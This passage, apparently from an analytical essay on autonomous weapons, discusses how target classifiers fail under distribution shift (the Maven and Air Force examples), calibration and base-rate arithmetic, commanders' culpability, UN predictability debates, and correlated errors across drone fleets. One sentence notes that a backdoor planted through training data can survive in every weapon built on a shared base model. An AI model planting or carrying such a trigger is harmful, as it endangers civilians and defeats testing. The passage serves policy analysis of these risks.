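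The meaning of an image changes when the same image needs a different label. If troops start travelling in civilian vans, a picture of a van is weaker evidence that its passengers are civilians. Colijn and Podar use "data drift" for cases where the training data no longer reflect the situation in which the model operates, and "model drift" for a wider group that includes changes in uniforms and legal definitions. A sharper camera does not help with changes of meaning, and retraining may do harm. If developers relabel vans as military because some of them carry troops, they put civilians who use vans at risk.

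### The same classifier on a different road

If military vehicles are rarer in the field than in testing, a larger share of a classifier's flags will be wrong. This is easy to overlook because the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. In a test on 500 of each, it flags 450 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so about 95% of its flags are right. An army then uses it on a road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military. It flags 18 of those and 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles, so about 27% of its flags are right.

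The usual accuracy figure, the share of all vehicles labelled correctly, does not reveal the problem. It rises from 92.5% on the test set to 94.9% on the second road, because most vehicles there are civilian and the classifier correctly leaves most of them unflagged. To make 95% of its flags right again while still catching 90% of the military vehicles, its developers would have to cut its wrong flags from one in 20 civilian vehicles to about one in 1,000.

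Early reports on the American Maven system may show software becoming less accurate in places its training data did not cover. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that detections made for special operations forces in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The figures come from different places and probably measure different things, so they need not conflict.

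### Missiles from above and tanks in snow

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test that became a standard example of distribution shift. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports that an experimental target-recognition program had done well at recognizing a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle. Testers then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data.

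The example comes from a general's spoken remarks. Defense One does not report how many images the test used or how the program's confidence was measured. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we cannot tell which caused the drop. The example is good evidence that a large, confident failure can happen, but we can infer little from it about how large such failures usually are.

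The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while the figure for Maven is about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so the 54-point gap between 84% and 30% is not a fair measure of how much worse Maven was. The figures also cover only how often Maven recognised or missed tanks, not how often it mistook something else for one.

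Manson gave a fuller account in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. The developers had trained Maven largely on drone footage from the Middle East. Once the algorithms worked well enough in deserts, the Americans tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise tanks or other objects in snow, and could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after the Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the software.

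Manson's range agrees with the reported 30% for snow, but both may come from her reporting for Bloomberg, so the match should not count as independent confirmation. She says Maven's staff struggled to judge whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no human baseline. The 84% figure for soldiers may therefore come from a separate or later comparison, and it is the least well supported of these numbers.

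### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Detection software has improved since these failures, but recent research on aerial pictures still finds the same weakness. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, report that vehicle detectors lose accuracy when road networks, types of vehicle, lighting or camera angle differ from those in training. They labelled new aerial pictures from New Zealand and Utah and used generative AI to make training images that resembled the new location. This raised a standard detection score by 4 to 23% compared with detectors trained only on the original location. Both places were at peace, and the tests did not involve people trying to hide vehicles.

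Gaps in training data also affect infrared cameras, which armies use at night. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds that infrared footage taken from drones differs substantially both between and within datasets, because altitude, terrain, weather and time of day vary. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which concerns cameras used to detect drones, identifies season and bad weather as conditions that training data must cover for reliable detection.

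Some differences from the training data do little damage. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) studied software that recognises drones by sound. Recordings from a second microphone formed a distinct cluster in the model's internal representation, so the change of equipment affected the model's input, but the researchers did not expect it to reduce performance much in their setting. They also found little sign that the sound of the drones changed with the season, although the background noise did. A commander cannot conclude that a weapon will fail just because the setting is unfamiliar, so someone has to test it there.

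Whether a system misses objects or detects ones that aren't there matters as much as how many errors it makes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a study in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a driving detector on one collection of street scenes and tested it on another. At the threshold they had chosen, most of its errors were missed objects. Cummings (2026), drawing lessons for weapons in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, lists missed detections first among four types of self-driving car crash in San Francisco. If the same holds for weapons, they will often overlook tanks in unfamiliar places, which endangers civilians mainly if the deployer responds by lowering the threshold.

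Evidence from the war in Ukraine is thinner and comes mostly from interested parties. In a 2026 report by Air Force Times, Ukrainian weapon maker Matviyuk calls autonomous targeting effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". He sells such weapons, so the limit he concedes is more informative than his claim that they work. Camouflage is a distribution shift that the enemy creates on purpose, as the Russians did when they painted stripes on their trucks.

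### Why a high score can be wrong

Armies could live with many of these errors if a weapon's confidence score fell whenever its accuracy did, since a threshold would then stop it from attacking. This requires calibration. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. In symbols, for every score s,

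P(correct | score = s) = s

A change in the mix of vehicles is enough to break calibration. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example is calibrated on its test set, where half the vehicles are military. Of every ten test vehicles that score 0.9 for "military", nine are military and one is civilian. The second road has 49 civilian vehicles for each military one. For every nine military vehicles that score 0.9 there, 49 civilian ones do too, so the label is right in nine cases out of 58, or about 16%. Engineers who know the new mix can correct the scores with the same arithmetic. If they assume the old mix, a threshold of 0.9 that looked cautious in tests will let through mostly wrong targets.

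A changed appearance is harder to correct. Many classifiers divide 100% among their labels, so if the only options are "tank", "lorry" and "car", a snow-covered combine harvester must get one of them. Its score depends on where the picture falls relative to the borders between labels, not on whether it resembles the training pictures, so an unfamiliar picture far from every border can receive a high score. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes some confident errors to chance patterns in an image's fine detail and proposes training that filters out much of that detail. It still describes calibration under unforeseen shifts as a significant challenge.

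Developers usually repair calibration with labelled examples. In temperature scaling, a common method, they divide the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that the final scores match the observed accuracy. The survey notes that this assumes the examples resemble the data the model will receive. An army about to enter a new country usually has no labelled pictures of the vehicles it will meet there. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) covers methods for engineers who have pictures from the new place but no labels. Many of these methods still use labelled data from the old place and try to make it represent the new one.

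Better-calibrated confidence scores do not restore lost accuracy either. In the second study discussed in the driving paper, Kuzucu and colleagues improved a detector's calibration in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. A calibrated score of 0.4 is useful if the weapon can hold its fire or ask an operator, but it does not help the weapon recognise objects.

### Retraining, monitoring and limits

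Experience in Ukraine shows that retraining can work and what it requires. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, describe American officers calling Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms, which the suppliers sometimes retrained overnight. According to Kraus, the American unit that used Maven was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine by May 2022, about three months after the invasion began. Russian tanks lined up on a road had meanwhile provided ideal training material. People also checked Maven's output, so its errors did not lead directly to strikes. An autonomous weapon with the same scores in the first weeks would not have had this protection.

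Retraining requires correctly labelled images, and labelling is expensive. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The agency that now oversees part of the project has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Since 2023 the Americans have collected many images of Chinese ships for a possible war, and their software has recognised a Chinese destroyer in demonstrations. The software is still not accurate enough, and a splash of seawater on the lens can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with one camera.

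Hughes doubted in 2019 that techniques for adapting a model to new surroundings would suit war, because they worked only with simple data. Fang and colleagues report gains that make that judgement look too pessimistic for aerial pictures. But their method needs some information about the new place, and adapted models are usually still less accurate there than in the original place.

Another remedy is software that detects when the data have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares how well and how quickly such monitors detect a shift in aerial pictures. Delay matters for a drone that flies for 15 minutes. A monitor may detect a visible change such as snow, but it cannot detect that the vans on a road now carry soldiers if the vans look the same as before.

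A fleet of drones could detect a change in the mix of vehicles from the share its classifier flags. The classifier in the example flags 47.5% of vehicles on the test set and 6.7% on the second road. If it still flags 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, the lower figure implies that about 2% of the vehicles on that road are military, since (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. This estimate needs hundreds of vehicles, so the drones would have to pool their counts, and it goes wrong if the vehicles' appearance has changed too.

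Limits on place and time avoid much of this problem by keeping the weapon where its developers' assumptions hold. Manson says American officials have argued to her that, in a war at sea, commanders would declare a box of ocean a war zone and give civilian vessels time to leave. Software that could detect a ship but not identify it might then be good enough. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) records Manson's point that a weapon that misses at sea hits water, whereas one that misses in a city hits civilians.

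In such a box, civilians' protection depends almost entirely on their having left. If 98% of the vessels inside are hostile, a weapon that attacked everything would be right 98% of the time. If some civilian boats remain, the classifier offers them almost no protection. The pilot of Flight 655 probably never heard the American warnings, and a fishing crew with a broken radio could miss an order to leave. Manson adds that the Americans would have to be careful of their own ships.

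A time limit helps because a weapon that attacks within minutes of launch probably meets the conditions its commander checked, while one that waits for weeks may not. Such limits are a burden for armies that most want autonomy when they have had the least time to prepare. Manson points out that algorithms unsuited to the terrain are a particular problem in the opening days of a war, when forces face new terrain and new enemy equipment at the same time. The legal duty to limit a weapon's use applies even when the limits are inconvenient.

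### Soldiers in an unfamiliar country

Soldiers also go to places their training did not cover. There is little systematic evidence about the errors they make in the first weeks of a posting, so any comparison with machines has to rely on individual cases and will be rough.

People are probably better at recognising objects that look unfamiliar than the models that can run on a cheap drone. A recruit who has never seen a tank in snow will usually recognise one, because he knows what a tank is and how snow changes the way things look.

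Soldiers have a much smaller advantage over machines when a new place differs in how common things are or what they indicate. The soldiers who shot at the Afghan girls cutting grass, and the observers who overlooked families sleeping through the day in Ramadan, applied assumptions from elsewhere, much as a classifier applies the proportions and associations in its training data.

Written intelligence can go out of date as well. In 2026 a strike hit a school in Iran, and US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school, and links this failure to ageing target databases. A soldier who trusted the target list would have made the same mistake as a weapon with the list in its memory.

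Some of Maven's supporters think machines would have prevented mistakes like these. Kraus quotes a team member who wrote that the ten civilians killed in Kabul would have lived if the military had put Maven's software on its drone feeds sooner. A good detector might have flagged the signs of a child that the team missed. But the team's main error was to mistake an aid worker's errands for an attack, and software that labels people, cars and bags does not correct that. No one knows how well Maven would have performed over Kabul in 2021, and six months later it could not recognise tanks in Ukraine.

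Soldiers can take correction in words more easily than machines can. An officer can tell a patrol in one sentence that farmers here carry sickles and that women take off their headscarves to work, and the patrol can use that information the same afternoon. Maven needed new satellite pictures, labels and a night of retraining to recognize tanks in snow. But advice can also mislead people. The warnings about Iranian F-14s probably helped lead the crew of the Vincennes to mistake an airliner for a fighter.

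A soldier in an unfamiliar country also usually knows that it is unfamiliar, and his commander can order him to hold fire when in doubt. The Air Force program reported 90% confidence while it was wrong three times out of four, so an order to hold fire below 90% would have done little. Soldiers can be confidently wrong too, but an army that has pictures from the new country can compare a classifier's confidence with its accuracy there before launching the weapon. Making the same comparison for a battalion that has not yet arrived is much harder.

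## What a commander can foresee, and when an error is culpable

An army that tests a classifier on pictures from the country it is about to enter can learn roughly how often the classifier will be wrong there, but not which vehicles it will misidentify or when. A commander who launches a weapon that uses the classifier therefore expects mistakes but cannot predict any particular one. The usual rules about blame fit this situation badly because they developed for people who were wrong about the target in front of them.

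### Blame for human mistakes

A soldier who fires on a civilian van because he takes it for an armoured vehicle has made a mistake of fact. Most people would excuse him if the mistake was honest and reasonable. It was honest if he really believed the van was an armoured vehicle, and reasonable if a careful soldier with the same information, and the same few seconds to use it, could have believed so too.

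Suppose the soldier's belief was honest, but he had binoculars and did not bother to use them. He did not mean to kill civilians, but he may be at fault for how he formed that belief. Lawyers grade fault by the attacker's state of mind. He acts with intent if he means to hit civilians or, in many legal systems, if he knows he almost certainly will. He is reckless if he is aware of a serious and unjustified risk that the van is civilian and fires anyway. He is negligent if he is unaware of the risk but a careful soldier would have noticed it.

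Courts disagree about how much fault a war crime requires. The tribunal that convicted General Galić held that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but that negligence is not. Bo cites a 2008 decision in which judges at the International Criminal Court set a higher bar, requiring direct intent, so that the attacker must aim at civilians. Under the court's statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. Even a careless mistake can therefore defeat a charge that requires intent, and the carelessness matters only as a reason to doubt the soldier's account.

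Few such cases reach a court. Bo attributes this partly to laws written mainly to punish intended harm, and partly to weak political will and a belief that some mistakes are inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how people who share a targeting decision each excuse themselves. The specialist who prepared the strike thinks the commander pushed him into an unrealistic estimate of casualties, while the commander thinks he acted on good information.

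### A weapon that errs once in two hundred

Imagine drones that find and attack military vehicles without further orders. In thorough tests they mistook one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one, and the engineers cannot explain why. The mistakes involved vans, buses and cars, in sun and in rain. A commander reads the test report and sends the drones over a road. They destroy several tanks and a family's minibus.

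Nobody could have predicted that the drones would attack that minibus. But the commander cannot plead a mistake of fact, because he had no belief about the minibus. He believed that the drones would wrongly attack about one civilian vehicle in 200, and he was right. His defence has to be that the risk was worth taking. If the testers had told him that the rate was one in 2,000, he would have been mistaken about the weapon. Most of the blame would then pass to the testers, provided he had good reason to trust their report.

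One possible view is that general knowledge of this kind is not enough for blame, because a person answers only for errors he could have foreseen individually. Heller comes close to this view when he compares autonomous weapons with missiles. In a passage that Bo quotes, he says that in a long war a normally reliable missile will probably malfunction at some point and kill civilians, and that the soldier who fired it is not criminally responsible if he "did not suspect that it might malfunction". But the drone commander does suspect it, because he has read the figure, and so does any officer who knows how often his missiles go astray. Heller's condition protects these officers only if it means that they had no reason to suspect the particular missile they fired.

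On that reading, however, it makes no difference to the commander's blame how many civilians he exposes to the drones. If each error is independent of the others, the risk grows as follows:

| Civilian vehicles the drones examine | Wrong attacks to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 140 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 400 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% |

A commander who sends the drones over 1,000 civilian vehicles will almost certainly kill somebody, although he can't foresee which vehicle they will hit any better than if he had sent them over ten. Not knowing whom he would hit does not excuse a man who fires blindly into a crowd. Requiring specific foresight for blame would also reward ignorance, because an army that stopped looking for the cause of the errors would foresee fewer of them, and its commanders would be safer from blame.

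The opposite view, that general knowledge is enough by itself to blame the commander whenever the drones kill civilians, makes too many people culpable. Every officer who posts sentries at a checkpoint knows that sentries sometimes shoot innocent drivers, so by this standard a commander could escape blame only by not fighting. Suppose that soldiers on the same road would wrongly attack one civilian vehicle in 100. By sending the drones instead, the commander halves the number of wrong attacks he should expect, and it would be odd to blame him for the safer choice.

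More plausibly, general knowledge makes the commander answerable for the risk he took. He is to blame if he could reasonably have reduced that risk and did not, or if the military gain did not justify it. To reduce it, he might have waited until a curfew emptied the road, or had an operator check each target. Launching the drones over 1,000 vehicles to destroy one lorry would be reckless, but launching them over ten to stop a tank column might not be. On this view, a commander who takes an unjustified risk does wrong when he launches, even if nobody dies.

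Because the cause of the errors is unknown, the commander cannot keep the drones away from it and can only let them examine fewer civilian vehicles. If he relies on the rate of one in 200, he also runs the risk that it is wrong, because the engineers cannot say whether the road has more of whatever causes the errors than the test site did. An enemy who discovers the cause could also add more of it.

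Some critics would reject the drones however few civilians were on the road. Holland Michel, in an article that Bo quotes, says it is not good enough for a military to promise that its systems are right 99.9% of the time if it cannot explain how they apply the law in the remaining cases. The drones are right about civilian vehicles only 99.5% of the time. But taken literally, the demand for an explanation would rule out soldiers too, because nobody could explain in advance how a battalion will apply the law when its soldiers misjudge.

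Additional Protocol I, a law-of-war treaty drafted in the 1970s, does not settle whether the attack in this example is the whole flight over the road or each drone's strike. If it is the whole flight, the strike on the minibus is incidental harm that the commander could expect, and the proportionality rule requires him to weigh such harm against the advantage of destroying tanks. If each strike is a separate attack, one of those attacks hit a civilian vehicle, and no soldier held an honest belief about the target that could excuse it.

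### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that go on learning while people use them. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control or predict what it does. Matthias argued that nobody can control or predict what a learning machine does, so blaming the maker or operator would be unfair. In his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

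Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that we cannot fairly hold the programmers, the commander or the machine responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they did not make its choices. The commander's orders influence those choices but do not determine them. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, whom a commander cannot fully control but who are not fully responsible either. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

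Both philosophers had in mind machines more independent than a drone that recognises vehicles. A classifier that stops learning before launch will normally give the same picture the same label every time, and its errors are unpredictable only because nobody understands them well enough. That kind of unpredictability may be enough for the argument if a commander answers only for errors he could have foreseen individually. If he answers for the risk, the responsibility gap shrinks to cases in which the risk was reasonable and civilians died anyway.

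Soldiers also leave such a gap, since nobody is to blame for an honest and reasonable mistake. Heller concludes that the gap left by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects it to be smaller because the weapons will misidentify fewer targets. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians, with someone to blame for three of the deaths, while drones would wrongly kill five, with nobody to blame. By Heller's measure the drones do better, because nobody is to blame for five deaths instead of seven. Someone who thinks like Sparrow could reply that investigators can ask each soldier why he fired, even if they end up excusing him, whereas nobody decided to attack the minibus.

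Bo rejects the comparison because it treats the existing gap in accountability for human errors as fixed. She suspects that armies sometimes call a failure of the whole system a "mistake" to avoid answering for it. If states investigated human errors better, the soldiers might have to answer for six deaths instead of three, and the comparison would no longer favor the drones.

### Who could answer instead of the commander

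One reply to Sparrow is that blame moves to the people who tested, approved or supplied the weapon. In the example, the testers reported the rate accurately, so they have a good defence. The official who approved the drones for use on any road, knowing the rate and that nobody could explain it, has a weaker defence.

Turning such blame into a criminal conviction would be difficult. Bo found that up to 2025 nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system, so her account of how courts might act is a prediction. A prosecutor must show that the accused committed the prohibited act, but the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, whom Bo cites, finds it unclear whether an attack caused by a software failure is an act of the commander. The prosecutor must also show that the accused caused the harm, which is hard when an approval and a strike are years apart.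 Courts often resolve such cases by asking what the accused could foresee, but Bo warns that some AI systems may be too opaque for that test to be applied. Because a drone does not commit crimes, the doctrine that holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes does not fit easily either.

Bo expects the law to adapt in two ways. Because people will mostly supervise weapons, prosecutors will charge them more often with failing to intervene than with ordering an unlawful attack. Courts will also rely less on intent, and will ask more often whether the accused knew or could understand the risk to civilians. For the drones, this focus on risk would make the test report the main evidence. Charges of failing to intervene would help less where a drone has no radio link, since nobody can intervene after launch and any fault must lie in the decision to launch.

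A second reply is that the state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. Even governments that resist new rules on autonomous weapons accept this well-established principle. But it covers only violations of the law, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2022) that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in war even if they acted lawfully. Under such a rule, the minibus family would receive compensation without having to show why the classifier failed. The rule would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be responsible, but it would give the state a reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes.

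The third reply is that a commander who uses a weapon he knows to be unpredictable accepts responsibility for what it does. This is persuasive if he chose the weapon freely and understood the figures. A lieutenant whose superiors gave her only these drones and ordered her to hold a road did neither, and convicting her alone would be the misplaced blame that Bo fears. She should answer for where and when she launched the drones, and her superiors for leaving her no alternative.

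### Catching unpredictability before the strike

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could approve the drones for attacks on armoured columns in empty desert but rule out their use on roads with civilian traffic. The reviewer would have to decide what error rate is acceptable, and Bo finds no agreement on that. She asks whether a weapon that is wrong half the time would be indiscriminate by nature, or whether it would have to be wrong 70% of the time. She also points to medical research in which people tolerated fewer errors from AI than from humans, so reviewers may hold a weapon to a stricter standard than a soldier.

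Some lawyers think a low error rate does not make an unexplained weapon lawful. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, conclude that using fully opaque AI could violate the law of war, because armies could not foresee or explain its effects. They do not object to machine learning as such, but they urge states to build in some interpretability during development and balance it against performance. The drones are not fully opaque, since their users know the overall error rate. But suppose another drone, whose errors engineers can explain, mistakenly attacks one civilian vehicle in 100. Someone trying to minimize deaths would prefer the drone that errs once in 200, while a reviewer who has to write limits on a drone's use might prefer the one whose errors he can describe.

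Kwik and Van Engers think this conflict will grow. Armies most want autonomy where radio links fail or people react too slowly, and simple, transparent software performs poorly in these often complex, changing places. They also warn against examining only the software that chooses targets, since the same cameras may guide the drone's flight, and the drone's position affects what the classifier sees.

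A review can also go out of date. Suppliers sometimes retrained Maven overnight during the war in Ukraine, and if developers did the same to the drones, nobody would know whether the rate was still one in 200. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, Pakistan supported a rule requiring states to also review significant modifications, and argued that this matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia wanted to delete the rule as superfluous. The United States proposed limiting it to changes that could make a weapon unlawful or substantially alter when an army may lawfully use it.

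The duty to take precautions in Article 57 applies later, to the people who plan or decide on a particular attack. With the drones, most verification has to happen before launch. The commander can check how many civilian vehicles use the road and at what hours, limit how long the drones search, and send fewer of them. If each drone can strike only once and he sends six, they cannot hit more than six civilian vehicles, however wrong the test report was. He should also consider an operator-guided weapon. But the law requires only what is feasible, and if the enemy is jamming his radio links, he will say that operator guidance is not feasible.

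### What states have agreed on predictability

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has argued for years about how predictable such a weapon must be. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The draft also recommends limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.

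Whether the drones pass the test depends partly on what "anticipated" means. Their commander can anticipate roughly how many wrong attacks they will make, but not which vehicles they will hit. They could pass if anticipating the number is enough, but would fail if he must anticipate each strike.

Under an earlier draft, states were to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the group's deletion of this wording. The text included the four terms again when the group met from 31 August to 4 September. The ICRC (2026) had said that meaningful human control requires a weapon to identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably.

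An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the disagreement. Pakistan said that a commander needs predictability to judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful, and reliability, meaning that the weapon consistently behaves as predicted, for that judgement to mean something. Investigators need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards who was accountable. Russia, speaking earlier in the session, said it still did not understand what the terms meant in practice and that including them without clarification would be a problem. The United States said that the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and wanted any such duty tied to rules such as distinction and precautions. Turkey objected to the chair's removal of "adequately", arguing that nobody can guarantee that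 a learning system, or any other complex system, is absolutely predictable.

Turkey was right that an unqualified standard would be impossible to meet, since soldiers could not meet it either. But "adequately" leaves open what the predictability must be adequate for. Another delegation suggested that the weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that keeps its use lawful. By that standard, the drones might be predictable enough for an empty desert, where the commander needs to know only that civilians are few, but not for a busy road.

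The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the report's safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. His summary used none of the four disputed terms. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it would join on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that each state conducts legal reviews according to its own existing duties.

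The review conference in November did not make any of this binding. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention's members decide by consensus. They settled for a two-year mandate that lets the expert group recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews reports that the ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC also pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

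An agreed standard of predictability is therefore unlikely before 2028, and it may not be binding. Until then, each state decides for itself whether a weapon that errs once in 200 for unknown reasons is predictable enough, usually in an unpublished review.

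## How one flaw repeats across a fleet

A fleet of drones that wrongly attacks one in 200 civilian vehicles could make those mistakes over a year or mostly in a single afternoon, with the same error rate. The timing depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because the weapons share a cause of failure. Scharre expects identical weapons to make correlated errors and soldiers to make separate ones. The record of the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado in 2003, partly supports this, but it also shows that a fleet can share a flaw for weeks without failing all at once.

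### How errors become correlated

For many weapons to err together, they must share a flaw and also meet whatever triggers it at about the same time.

A maker trains one model and installs it on every drone of a type, so a green lorry that fools one drone will fool any other that sees it from much the same angle. Different models can also share a flaw through their training data. If two companies train their models on pictures in which nearly all military trucks are green, both models may come to rely on colour.

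A third route is a shared base model. Developers often start with a general model that someone else trained on millions of pictures, then adjust it to their own labels with far fewer pictures. A weakness in the base model, or a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted through the training data), may survive in every weapon built on it, even if rival companies made the weapons.

An update can also give a whole fleet a new flaw within a day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

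The surroundings often trigger the flaw. Snow in a valley can affect every drone there without affecting identical drones in the next country. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, signals from the many electronic systems in use interfered with one another and confused radars, according to an Army report described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Weapons may also trigger errors in each other. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol suggested that two similar Patriot radars in the same mode can produce a "ghost" missile when they track the same aircraft, though he presented this as a guess.

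### How correlation changes the number of errors

Suppose a fleet makes N engagements, each with the same chance p of being an error. Let r be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the engagements are either all errors or all correct. The expected number of errors is Np whatever r is, but the variance, a measure of how widely the number spreads around that average, depends heavily on r. Each engagement contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds rp(1 − p). Together they give

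variance = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and indicates how far a typical result is from the average. If one engagement is an error, the chance that another one is too rises from p to p + r(1 − p). For 1,000 engagements with an error rate of 1%, the figures are:

| Correlation r | Average number of errors | Standard deviation | Chance of a second error, given a first |
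|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 | 100% |

In a fleet of 1,000 drones, a correlation of 0.01 between the errors of any two drones more than triples the standard deviation of the total number of errors, compared with a fleet whose errors are independent. The variance is multiplied by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, because each drone's errors are correlated with those of 999 others. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two drones.

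The formula does not determine how bad the worst days are. Suppose two fleets each make 1,000 engagements a day and r is 0.1 for both. The first might make about 109 errors on one day in eleven and none on the others. The second might make nine errors on an ordinary day and, on one day in 1,000, get every engagement wrong. Both average about ten errors a day with nearly the same standard deviation, but only the second can lose control of a whole battlefield.

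### Why testing a few units reveals little

Suppose an army tests 20 drones on 50 vehicles each, all in the same place and weather. If the outcomes of any two trials have a correlation r of 0.1, the N = 1,000 trials give only as much information about the average error rate as about ten independent trials, by the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)r). Adding drones hardly helps, because this figure can never exceed 1/r, which is ten. The testers would learn more by taking one drone to many places in different weather.

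Testers would still probably miss a rare trigger. If the second fleet fails completely on one day in 1,000, a month of testing would have a 97% chance of not including such a day. The testers would then measure an error rate of 0.9%, close to the true average of 1%, and have no sign that the fleet can fail completely. To have a 95% chance of seeing one such day, they would need about 3,000 days of tests. Testing more drones would not shorten this, since they would all be flying on the same days.

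Shared flaws do make testing easier in one respect. If testers guess the right condition, they can expose the flaw in every copy by testing a single drone, whereas they would learn little about the rest of a battalion by testing one soldier in snow.

### When many users rely on one algorithm

When many users rely on one algorithm, economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same applicants. Each can rank them with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. In some cases each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had kept their evaluators. If the algorithm underrates a good applicant, both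 firms miss her, while a separate evaluator might have noticed her. Hiring can get worse in this way without any unusual event to trigger a failure.

Firms compete for the same applicants, but drones over different valleys assess different vehicles, so the result matters for weapons mainly where several of them examine the same object.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether shared components lead to shared errors, using datasets from fairness research. It compared how often every model failed the same person with how often that would happen if the models failed independently. Sharing training data reliably made these joint failures more common. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers had adapted it. The evidence that shared base models cause joint failures is therefore weaker, and none of it comes from weapons.

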